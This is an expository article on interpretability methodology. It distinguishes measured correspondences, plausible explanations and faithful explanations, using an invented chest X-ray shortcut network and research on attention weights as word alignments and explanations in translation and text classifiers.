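# Alignment, plausible explanation and faithful explanation in interpretability

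## Three things a reading of a model can be

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers therefore have to infer how the model works, and the result is a reading of the model. A reading may be a label on one component, a highlighted region of an image, a wiring diagram or a paragraph of English.

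A reading of a model can report a match in the data between something in the network and something outside it, convince the people who hear it, or describe the computation that produced the output. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, though researchers often write as if it were. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording of each claim with what the method could establish. For about half of the claims, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method had established. They describe the work as a pilot study and attribute the problem to the field's young vocabulary rather than to the findings.

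### An invented network

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that on. The list at a given layer for a given input is the network's *activation* there. (A language model has one such list for each position in the text.) If x is the input and the network has n layers, then a₀ = x, each later activation is aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), where fₖ is the function layer k computes, and the last activation aₙ is the output y. Each number in the list belongs to a *unit*, and a unit between input and output is a *hidden unit*. A *feature* is a unit, or a direction across several units, that researchers treat as one element of what the model represents. Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely by geometry, so it takes further evidence to show whether the feature means anything to a person.

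Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays and a network that flags patients with lung disease. For each image, s is 1 if there is a shadow on the lung and 0 if not, and m is 1 if the corner has a mark that portable scanners print and 0 if not. Staff use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to stand, so the mark and the shadow tend to appear together. The two agree in 950 images, 475 with both and 475 with neither. Another 25 images have only the shadow, and 25 have only the mark. The network has a single hidden layer of two units. Unit h1 copies s, unit h2 copies m, and the output copies h2.

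An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see how it affects the output. Here the experimenter runs the network on an image, flips one hidden unit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and lets the rest of the computation continue.

| | h1 (shadow) | h2 (scanner mark) |
|---|---|---|
| Images in which the unit agrees with the output | 950 | 1,000 |
| Outputs that change when the experimenter flips the unit | 0 | 1,000 |

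In the 50 images where the lung shadow and the mark differ, the model's output matches the mark every time. Someone who examined only h1 would find a unit that tracks the shadow and predicts the output 95% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the model bases its output on the shadow.

Real networks use such shortcuts. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on watermarks showing which hospital had treated the patient, whereas a radiologist would have looked at the lungs. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the usual shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a network by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that scored 0.940 on images with drains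 and 0.770 on images without. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Pedersen and colleagues' own tests of MedCLIP, a medical image model, showed a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. They also had reason to distrust the labels, because three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

### What each reading relates, and what would establish it

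A *correspondence* is a measured match between two things, most often a component of the model and a human concept. Researchers measure it with a count of agreements, a correlation, or the accuracy of a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activation. A careful researcher also checks the match on new inputs and compares it with chance. In the X-ray network, h1 corresponds to the shadow in all 1,000 images and to the output in 950, so a person who saw only h1 could predict the output with an error rate of 5%.

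Joshi and colleagues put this kind of evidence on the lowest rung of a "causal ladder" that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In their example, if the activations at some layer of a language model predict whether it will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This alone doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal. In the X-ray case, the common cause is illness, which is outside the network. Illness produces the shadow, and the hospital tends to use the portable scanner for ill patients.

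A match of this sort also depends on the habits that produced it. At a second hospital, where staff used portable scanners for a random half of all patients, h1 would agree with the output only half the time, even though the network had not changed. This is one reason to test medical networks outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to measure how well such networks carry over from one hospital system to another.

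A *plausible explanation* is one that people find convincing, whether or not the model works that way. Only the audience can supply evidence that an explanation is plausible, through ratings, choices or signs of trust. "The model saw the shadow" sounds right to a radiologist because a radiologist would have looked at the shadow. Other audiences may judge differently. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) remark in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a notion such as "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and gibberish to the patient.

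A user study with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students shows how much expertise can affect this judgement. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked participants whether they would recommend a series of imaginary image classifiers, including some that told pneumonia from pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The researchers drew the highlighted regions themselves and gave each picture a made-up score for how well the explanation matched the model's behaviour, so that good and bad scores came with both sensible and senseless regions. Participants who knew the subject trusted a model when the highlighting fell where they would have looked. Those without that knowledge tended to follow the score, though not all of those results were statistically significant.

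The experts' behaviour is sometimes reasonable. If a trustworthy explanation shows that a model attends to the wrong part of the lung, a doctor is right to reject the model. The harm occurs when the highlighting falls on the right part of the lung and the doctor recommends the model despite a score indicating that the explanation misdescribes it. Any praise for the lay participants should also take into account that they had a score to follow, which real explanations seldom include.

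A *faithful explanation* accurately describes the computation that produced the output. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the inside of the model, not on anyone's opinion of the explanation. The most direct evidence comes from interventions, which provide information that counting cannot. Let P(y = 1 | h1 = 1) be the share of positive outputs among images in which h1 is 1. This is 475 out of 500, or 0.95, and the share where h1 is 0 is 0.05. Let P(y = 1 | do(h1 = 1)) be the share of positive outputs when the experimenter forces h1 to be 1 in every image. This is 0.5, the proportion of images with a scanner mark, and forcing h1 to 0 also gives 0.5. The large difference in the observed shares therefore disappears under intervention. The difference for h2 remains, since forcing h2 to 1 makes every output positive and forcing it to 0 makes every output negative.

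If the shadow and the mark had agreed in all 1,000 images, no image would contradict the story about the shadow, and h1 and h2 would predict the output equally well. We could still tell h1 and h2 apart by flipping them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar case, a study of shortcut learning in which every pneumothorax case in the training data also has a chest drain, so a classifier can score well by detecting either one.

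In the invented network, anyone can check the interventions against the wiring. Real networks have no wiring that a person can read at a glance, so an intervention there supports a narrower conclusion. According to Joshi and colleagues, a researcher who changes an activation and sees refusals change can claim that the change had this effect under the conditions tested, but not that it reveals *the* mechanism of refusal, since other routes through the network might also produce refusals. Although the definition of faithfulness is firm, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers assess it through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary by task and model.

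A faithful explanation of a model may also fail to explain the phenomenon the model predicts. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model predicts a phenomenon, what the model relies on to predict it, and whether the model arrives at its outcomes in the same way the phenomenon does. For example, "The output copies the scanner mark" is a perfectly faithful explanation of the X-ray network but explains nothing about lung disease.

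### None of the three implies another

The shadow story has a correspondence behind it and is plausible, but it is not faithful. Showing that the three properties are logically independent requires a few more cases.

A correspondence can look strong and still be meaningless. Suppose a much larger network has a million hidden units, and each is compared with something irrelevant, such as whether the patient's record number is odd. If every unit did no better than a coin toss, the best of the million would still agree with the record numbers in about 575 of the 1,000 images. Considered alone, that match looks far beyond chance, but it explains nothing, no doctor would believe it, and it would disappear in the next thousand images. Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that well-designed metrics can end up validating structure that hardly differs from random baselines.

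A faithful explanation can be very implausible. Suppose h2 responded to noise in the portable scanner's images that is too fine to see, instead of the printed mark that the original network used. Pedersen and colleagues list scanner-specific noise among the shortcuts a network might use. A faithful explanation would then highlight pixels scattered across the whole image, including the ribs and background. A radiologist would probably conclude that the explanation software was broken. *ExSum* (2022) argues that for some models, correct explanations should score badly on agreement with human expectations. It adds that when two explanations are equally correct, the one closer to what people expect is easier to understand, and may be preferable for that reason.

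An explanation can be plausible without corresponding to anything in the model. A program could attach the sentence "there is fluid at the base of the left lung" to each flagged X-ray, and doctors would accept it even if no unit in the network tracked fluid.

A statement can also be faithful when a search for correspondences would find nothing. Suppose two units, u and v, are each on in half of the images, independently of one another, and the output is on when exactly one of them is on. Each unit then agrees with the output in half of the images, which is no better than chance. But flipping u changes the output for every image. The statement "Unit u takes part in every decision" is therefore true of this network, even though counting agreements between u and the output would not suggest it.

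### The trouble with "alignment"

"Plausible" and "faithful" are standard terms. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) calls the distinction "foundational to interpretability research" and credits its formal statement to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Newer arguments also rely on it, including the claim by Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a description can identify an internal state without explaining what the state does. The term paired with faithfulness varies somewhat. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses readability, the extent to which people can understand an explanation. Readability is related to plausibility but differs from it, because a person can understand an explanation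 without believing it.

The measured match has no settled name. Joshi and colleagues use the terms "association" and "decodability". Marconato and colleagues report "concept accuracy" as the usual term for how well learned concepts match human annotations. Many researchers say "alignment", which causes serious confusion because the word already has several other meanings.

In machine translation, a word alignment pairs the words of a sentence with the words of its translation, such as "house" with "maison". In work on concepts, alignment is between a model's concepts and human ones, and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) uses the word for the process of matching them. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) is broader and covers comparisons between individuals, between cultures, between measurements in neuroscience, and between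 humans and machines. All of these are correspondences in the sense defined above.

In Han and colleagues' study, by contrast, an explanation is aligned when the regions it highlights are consistent with prior knowledge, as when a map for a dog detector highlights the dog. *ExSum* uses "human alignment" in much the same way. Alignment in this sense is a form of plausibility, or at least its most common source.

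Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, use "alignment" in a sense close to faithfulness. They reserve "explanatory alignment" for explanations that directly construct the prediction. They imagine a cancer detector that relies on irrelevant artefacts in the scan, while an explanation added afterwards highlights plausible tissue, and they call that explanation misaligned. Han and colleagues would have to call the same explanation aligned but unfaithful, although the two papers do not disagree about any fact.

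*Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines faithfulness itself as an alignment. It scores each concept in a question twice, once for its true causal effect on the model's answer and once for the effect that the model's explanations imply, and measures faithfulness as the correlation between the two sets of scores. For the X-ray network, the true effects are 0 for the shadow and 1 for the mark, while the shadow story implies 1 and 0, so the correlation is −1, the worst possible score.

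"Alignment" has two further uses. In the theory of causal abstraction, an alignment map is the function that links parts of a network to the variables of a proposed algorithm. In public debate, "AI alignment" mostly means the effort to build systems that share human values, which is not the subject here. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align values, which presupposes that these are different tasks. "Correspondence" is the better working word for a measured match because it doesn't carry these other meanings.

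### Two maps

Marconato and colleagues distinguish a match with human concepts from faithfulness to the model. They consider explainers that account for a network's prediction in terms of concepts, such as "red" or "car", instead of individual pixels. Their account uses three sets of variables. M is the network's internal representation. H is the vocabulary of concepts that a particular person understands and can name. Ĥ ("H-hat") is the set of concepts that the explainer extracts from M and shows to the person. They define alignment as a property of the map from H to Ĥ, and faithfulness as a property of the map between M and Ĥ. Because the maps are different, they call the two properties orthogonal, meaning that an explainer can have either one without the other.

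Their notion of alignment requires more than agreement in a dataset. They picture a person with a knob for each human concept and a display of the machine's concepts. Turning a knob intervenes on that concept, and the person watches what changes on the display. Two conditions must hold before the person can safely give a machine concept the name of a human one. Each machine concept must respond to only one human concept, however much the others change. Its average response must also always rise or always fall as that concept's knob is turned up, so that the person can anticipate it. In the 1,000 X-rays, h1 agrees with the scanner mark 950 times, but turning the mark's knob while the shadow is held fixed does not change h1, so h1 can be named "shadow" but not "mark".

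In the X-ray network, either map can fail while the other holds. Let M be the pair (h1, h2), and suppose one explainer extracts only h1. This matches the doctor's concept of a shadow perfectly, but h2 cannot be recovered from h1. Since the output copies h2, any explanation based on h1 alone omits the unit that determines the output. Suppose another explainer extracts the sum h1 + h2 and the difference h1 − h2. Simple arithmetic recovers both units, but the doctor can name neither quantity, because turning the shadow's knob changes both, and so does turning the mark's.

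Marconato and colleagues call the ability to recover M from Ĥ a solid basis for faithfulness, which is suitably cautious wording. An explainer that extracted h1 and h2 separately would lose no information and would match the doctor's vocabulary, but it could still credit the decision to h1 because of that 95%. A reversible map guarantees that the information survives the translation, but finding out which part of it the output depends on requires interventions on h1 and h2.

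In practice, though, the maps are related. Marconato and colleagues estimate that if the human concepts are yes-or-no and the network scrambles them, learning a reversible map from M to Ĥ may take up to 2^ℓ annotated examples, where ℓ is the number of concepts. If the network's representation is already aligned with the person's, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ. For 20 concepts, the first case could take about a million examples, and the second a few dozen at most if each concept takes one or two. A network whose parts already correspond to human concepts therefore takes far fewer annotated examples to explain faithfully, although the correspondence doesn't prove that a given explanation is faithful.

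Neither map includes plausibility. Marconato and colleagues concede that a person can misread an explanation made of perfectly aligned concepts through inattention, confusion or overload. A person can just as easily be persuaded by an explanation whose concepts match nothing in the network.

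## Attention weights read as word alignments and as explanations, 2014 to 2021

Machine translation relied on word alignments, which link words to their translations, well before it used neural networks. These links need not be one to one. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) gives an English–Chinese example in which "Australia" links to one Chinese word, while "diplomatic" and "relations" both link to another. If the source sentence has m words and the translation has n, an alignment is a set of pairs (j, i), where j is a position in the source sentence, from 1 to m, and i is a position in the translation, from 1 to n.

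Statistical translation systems, which preceded neural ones, built translations from a large table of phrases compiled from word alignments. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that these alignments could also serve as an explanation, since every phrase in the translation came from one identifiable phrase in the source. In these systems, the correspondence between words was also a faithful account of the computation. Neural systems had no phrase table, but from 2014 they had attention weights, which looked so much like word alignments that it was tempting to read them the same way.

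### How a network computes attention

Early neural translation systems used an encoder to turn the source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder to write the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that a single list was too small for long sentences. They kept a separate list hⱼ for each source word j and gave the decoder a new mixture of these lists for each word of the translation.

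Their encoder is a pair of recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update a running state at each word. One network reads forwards and the other backwards, and their two states at word j together make up hⱼ. This activation therefore holds information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words near word j.

Let sᵢ₋₁ be the decoder's state just before it produces word i of the translation. A small network a scores how well each source position fits that state:

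eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The weighted sum of the activations is the context vector, which goes into the calculation of the next word:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

Nobody tells the network which words belong together. The scoring network learns along with everything else, from pairs of sentences.

Suppose a network is translating "Marie est partie" as "Marie left" and has just produced "Marie". If the scores for the three French words are 0, 1 and 2, their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Two-thirds of the mixture comes from the position of "partie", which means "left".

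Bahdanau and his co-authors plotted attention weights for translations from English into French as a grid, with a column for each source word, a row for each word of the translation and a brighter square for a larger weight. The bright squares ran mostly down the diagonal. They ran backwards where "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", because French reverses the order. When "the man" became "l'homme", the weight for the French article was split between "the" and "man". This is sensible, since the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun, and a rigid one-to-one link would have missed that dependence.

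They printed four of these grids, three of them for sentences picked at random from the test sentences with 10 to 20 words and no unknown vocabulary. They judged that the alignments agreed well with intuition, and they took the grids to show which source positions mattered more for each translated word. Agreement with intuition is evidence that a reading is plausible. Four grids could not establish how often the weights match the links that people draw, let alone whether the weights explain the output.

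### Matching the links that people draw

To measure the match, researchers need *gold links*, which human annotators have drawn. The annotators mark a set S of sure links and a larger set P of possible links, which contains S and leaves room for doubtful cases. If A is the set of links that a program proposes, its *alignment error rate* is

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count the links in a set. A perfect score is 0. Attention produces weights rather than links, so the usual practice is to link each word of the translation to the source word with the largest weight.

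For "Marie est partie", the sure links are Marie–Marie and partie–left. The link est–left is only possible, because "est" is an auxiliary verb with no English word of its own. The largest of the weights 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 links "left" to "partie". If "Marie" also links to "Marie", the error rate is 1 − (2 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0. If the largest weight had fallen on "est", one of the two links would be sure and both would be possible, since sure links also count as possible, and the error rate would be 1 − (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.25. If it had fallen on the French "Marie", the rate would be 1 − (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.5.

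Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with the word links that fast-align, a statistical alignment program, produced for the same sentences. In five of the six translation directions, the source word with the largest attention weight matched fast-align's link 72.5% to 78.0% of the time. From German into English, the figure was 14.9%. In the example sentence they printed, every attention link seemed to be off by one word. Errors by fast-align are unlikely to explain so large a gap, since it also supplied the links for English into German, where the match was 77.2%. Translation quality was high in both directions. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation and called the German–English result an outlier, although they had seen equally large divergences under other data conditions.

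A network can evidently translate well even when its attention doesn't match the word alignment. Koehn and Knowles observe that attention plays a broader role than alignment. Translating a verb may also require information about its subject and object, and each hⱼ already includes information from the rest of the sentence. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, likewise attribute the differences to attention on context words that influence the current translation. On this view, a high attention weight away from the gold link may show something true about the network.

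Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, identified a problem that would remain however closely attention weights matched word alignments. Suppose that after "Marie" the decoder gives a high probability to "left" and a lower one to "has", as the start of "has left". A reader would trace "left" to "partie" and "has" to "est". But the attention scores depend only on sᵢ₋₁ and the source activations, and are computed before either word is produced. The weights are therefore the same whichever word follows, and cannot show which source word explains that choice. They can still describe what information went into the step, which is a weaker claim.

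As an alternative, Ding and his co-authors used *saliency*. Each source word enters the network as a list of numbers called its embedding. For a particular output word, they took the gradient of its probability with respect to that embedding, which is the rate at which the probability changes as each number changes. They then multiplied the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and added up the results. A large positive total means that the source word raised the probability of the output word. Single gradients were erratic, so they averaged over 30 copies of the input with random noise added.

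They tested the method on 508 German–English sentence pairs with gold links, and made each network produce the human translation so that the links would apply. Smoothed saliency lowered the error rate from 42.8% to 31.4% for a recurrent network. For a Transformer, the newer architecture that now underlies most language models, it lowered the rate from 53.4% to 36.4%, although they had tuned the noise on 30 of the test pairs. The same smoothing made the alignments from attention worse in most cases. Fast-align and GIZA++, an older statistical aligner, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

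The networks therefore contained alignment information that matched human links better than their attention weights did. But a lower error rate means only that the links from saliency are closer to those annotators drew, not that saliency is faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to avoid using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, because the right alignment is often ambiguous.

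### "Attention is not explanation"

Attention had meanwhile spread beyond translation. An attention-based text classifier computes a single set of weights over the words in a text, and researchers often highlighted the heavily weighted words in colour, as if these were the reasons for the classification. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

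They trained networks on seven binary classification tasks. Two involved classifying film reviews by sentiment. The others were detecting drug reactions in tweets, distinguishing hockey from baseball and world news from business news, and identifying diabetes and the type of anaemia from hospital notes. They also trained networks to answer questions about CNN stories and three sets of artificial puzzles, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of their results concern a recurrent encoder that reads in both directions. For comparison, they used a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

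For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. With the recurrent encoder, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. It was 0.37 on the longer film reviews, which means the two rankings put about 69% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. With the simple encoder, the average τ ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They also ranked words using a deletion test, which removes one word at a time and records how the output changes. For the recurrent encoder, these rankings agreed similarly weakly with the attention rankings, with τ from 0.05 to 0.44.

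Next, they changed only the network's attention weights. In one film review, the largest weight fell on "waste" and the network gave a 0.01 probability of a positive verdict. Shuffling the weights at random among the words moved that output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for *adversarial* attention, the weights that differ most from the original while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and still produced an output of 0.01. They measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose distance from the original was close to that maximum.

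This can happen because of how the yes-or-no networks compute their prediction, ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ), where θ is a list of learned numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This equals σ(Σₜ αₜuₜ) with uₜ = θ · hₜ, so the prediction depends on a weighted average of one number per word. The recurrent encoder can spread information across the sentence. If it makes uₜ equal −4.6 at every word, the prediction is 0.01 whatever the weights are. The network could then have made the same prediction from any other word as from the coloured one. Jain and Wallace suspected something like this, and the stronger correlations for the simple encoder, which cannot mix information between words, support their suspicion.

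There were exceptions, such as hospital notes that did point to diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words carried the evidence. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth, that unimportant words may add noise to τ, and that a prediction may have several good explanations. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) made a simpler change in text classifiers, setting the largest weight to zero, and the decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases.

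### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but criticized the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, which detached them from the parameters that normally compute them, and had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Their search also had a great deal of freedom, because the average film review has 179 tokens (words or punctuation marks), which gave them 179 weights to adjust and only one output to hold steady. Moreover, the first explanation may still be true even if a second exists.

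Their own experiments covered six of the yes-or-no tasks. They first tested whether the networks needed attention at all by retraining them with equal weights on every word. This made almost no difference on the two news tasks (0.960 against 0.964 on one, 0.934 against 0.942 on the other, in F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1). They dropped both tasks, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept the short film reviews, a borderline case.

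Then they trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights hardly varied on the short reviews but varied a good deal on hospital notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those notes less impressive.

To address their own objection, they trained a complete adversarial network to copy the original's predictions on every text while keeping its attention as different as possible. This worked to a degree on all four remaining tasks. The adversarial networks matched the original's accuracy, and their predictions were within 0.036 of the original's on average, while their attention diverged from it by more than 0.4 on average. The weights were therefore easy to manipulate, as Jain and Wallace had said, although the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated how easy.

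Finally, they imposed weights from various sources on a simple classifier that processes each word without its neighbours. If adversarial weights are as good an account of the text as the original ones, they should be as useful to this classifier.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
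| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple classifier, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple classifier, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple classifier, the recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple classifier, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself. Adversarial weights seriously hurt its performance except on anaemia, where the adversarial network had stayed closer to the original. Learned attention therefore picks out words that matter for the task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to a different model. In this report's terms, it establishes a correspondence between the weights and the informative words, but does not show whether the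 recurrent network used those words to reach its verdict.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations. In their view, work that offered attention as a plausible rationale was still valid, but anyone who wanted the one true account of a model's reasoning had reason to be cautious. The two papers disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest, and much of their remaining disagreement is about whether a faithful explanation has to be the only one.

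### Different weights, same translation

Jain and Wallace had left out translation. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) examined it in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*. A translation network chooses each output word from a vocabulary of 50,000, so its output is much less likely to stay the same by chance than in Jain and Wallace's tasks. In one German sentence, "verfügbar" had the most weight when the network produced "accessible". The researchers gave "verfügbar" no weight and "alle" ("everyone") the most, and the network still produced "accessible".

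They repeated this across a test set, changing the weights for one output word at a time. They counted function words, such as "the" and "is", separately from content words, which carry most of the meaning.

| Change to the attention weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights | 33% | 6% |
| Make all weights equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest weight | 52% | 15% |
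| At least one of these three changes | 68% | 21% |
| Set every weight to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Keep only the largest weight | 71% | 83% |

Because function words made up 68% of the output, about 53% of all words survived at least one of the three misleading changes. This is a lower bound, since a fuller search would find more. Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention weights cannot reliably explain a translation network's decisions. The end-of-sentence signal survived a misleading change 94% of the time, so the weights don't help an engineer understand why a translation stops too early.

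The same figures give more support to attention as an explanation for content words. For 79% of them, none of the three changes preserved the word, while keeping only the most heavily weighted position preserved 83%. An explanation that names that position is therefore often right about where the network got "accessible" or "planet". Function words depend more on the translation so far. They still depend partly on the source, since almost none survived when every weight was zero (the few that did were all commas), but the exact distribution of the weights matters less.

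### Wrong as an alignment, right about the model

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, studied what happens when a predicted word depends mostly on the translation so far. They trained a Transformer on 1.9 million German–English sentence pairs and compared its attention with gold-standard word alignments for another 508 pairs. Each layer of a Transformer has several units called heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. They averaged the weights across heads and used the largest one to align each word. The best layer had an error rate of 47.7%.

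Most of the mistakes followed a pattern in which successive words of the translation had their largest weight on the full stop at the end of the German sentence or on the invisible marker after it. Error types involving these two tokens made up 60.6% of the total. These weights are wrong as alignments because a full stop does not translate to a word such as "gentlemen".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to the German input, left the translation so far intact, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. They then added noise to the translation and left the German intact. The two variances estimate how much the word depends on the source and how much on the preceding translation. In their main example, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the preceding translation, especially on "ladies". An English speaker could supply "gentlemen" after "ladies and" without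 seeing the German. The attention weight went to the end of the German sentence at such predictable words.

The reason is that a position's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as on its attention weight. In a Transformer, an attention head computes the sum zₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼvⱼ, where the value vector vⱼ is a learned transformation of the encoder's activation at position j. Position j therefore contributes αₜⱼvⱼ. The layer combines the results from its heads and adds them to the decoder's representation of the translation so far. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the end marker's value vector had a length of almost zero in every head. Suppose its length is 0.01 and that of an ordinary word is 1. A weight of 0.9 on the marker contributes 0.009, while the remaining 0.1 on the word contributes 0.1, about eleven times as much. Putting more weight on the marker thus reduces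 the source's contribution, and the decoder relies more on the preceding English to predict the next word. In all five training runs from different random starts, the network learned to give one position a value vector of almost zero length, although in one run that position was the full stop.

Across the whole test set, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words had more than half their attention weight on the end tokens, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals. This is roughly what one would expect if the pattern tracks how predictable a word is from its context.

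In the X-ray network, the unit that matched the lung shadow had no effect on the output. Here, the attention weights match human word links poorly, but the mismatches are informative about the computation. Ferrando and Costa-jussà reduced the error rate to 39.3% by setting the weights on the end tokens to zero before choosing the largest, and to 38.5% by also counting the heads that contributed most more heavily. The corrected grid looks more like a translator's alignment, but it has lost the squares that showed where the network was not using the source.

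The paper's full title adds that attention weights "largely explain model predictions", which is true with some qualifications. A reader who saw only the weights would conclude that the full stop was important. The reader would also need the lengths of the value vectors to see that attending to the full stop was a way of using nothing from the source. The close comparison between weights and noise tests comes from one sentence, and the experiments cover one language pair. Ding and his co-authors' argument about timing also still applies. The weights show how much of the source entered a step, and from where, but not why the network preferred one word to another.

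### Attention maps in 2026

The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation rested mainly on tests of recurrent networks, and the percentages from those tests are weak evidence about current language models, most of which are Transformers. The question is still open. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes attention weights as contested evidence about a model's mechanism and criticises the earlier studies for relying on classifiers and sensitivity analysis. Its experiments, on language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, shift 16–24% of the attention and confirm the shift before testing whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

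*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives little support for reading importance directly from an attention map. It compared five kinds of intervention in a model's run, using 36 matched cases. The intervention that received the most attention from the model had no effect on the behaviour under study, and the only one that had an effect received less. The study was small and measured attention in a single layer.

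*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models told not to use a certain word. In the difficult cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. The paper therefore treats attention weights as a signal of routing, which does not directly show what information the model uses. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's end marker is the clearest example of the difference between routing and use, since most of the weight could go to that position even though it had almost no information to pass on.

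## Separating plausible from faithful explanations, 2016 to 2023

In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, another way besides attention to highlight the words or pixels behind a decision. LIME can explain a single output of any model. It hides random parts of the input, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. A large weight marks a part of the input that pushed the model towards its answer. In a well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

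Researchers often judged such methods by how sensible the highlights looked, or by how well they matched the parts a person would mark. Neither criterion separates plausible explanations from faithful ones. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups proposed tests to distinguish them.

### What counts as evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg set out the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations in a 2020 opinion paper, crediting both definitions to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter. Their own contribution is mostly an argument about evidence.

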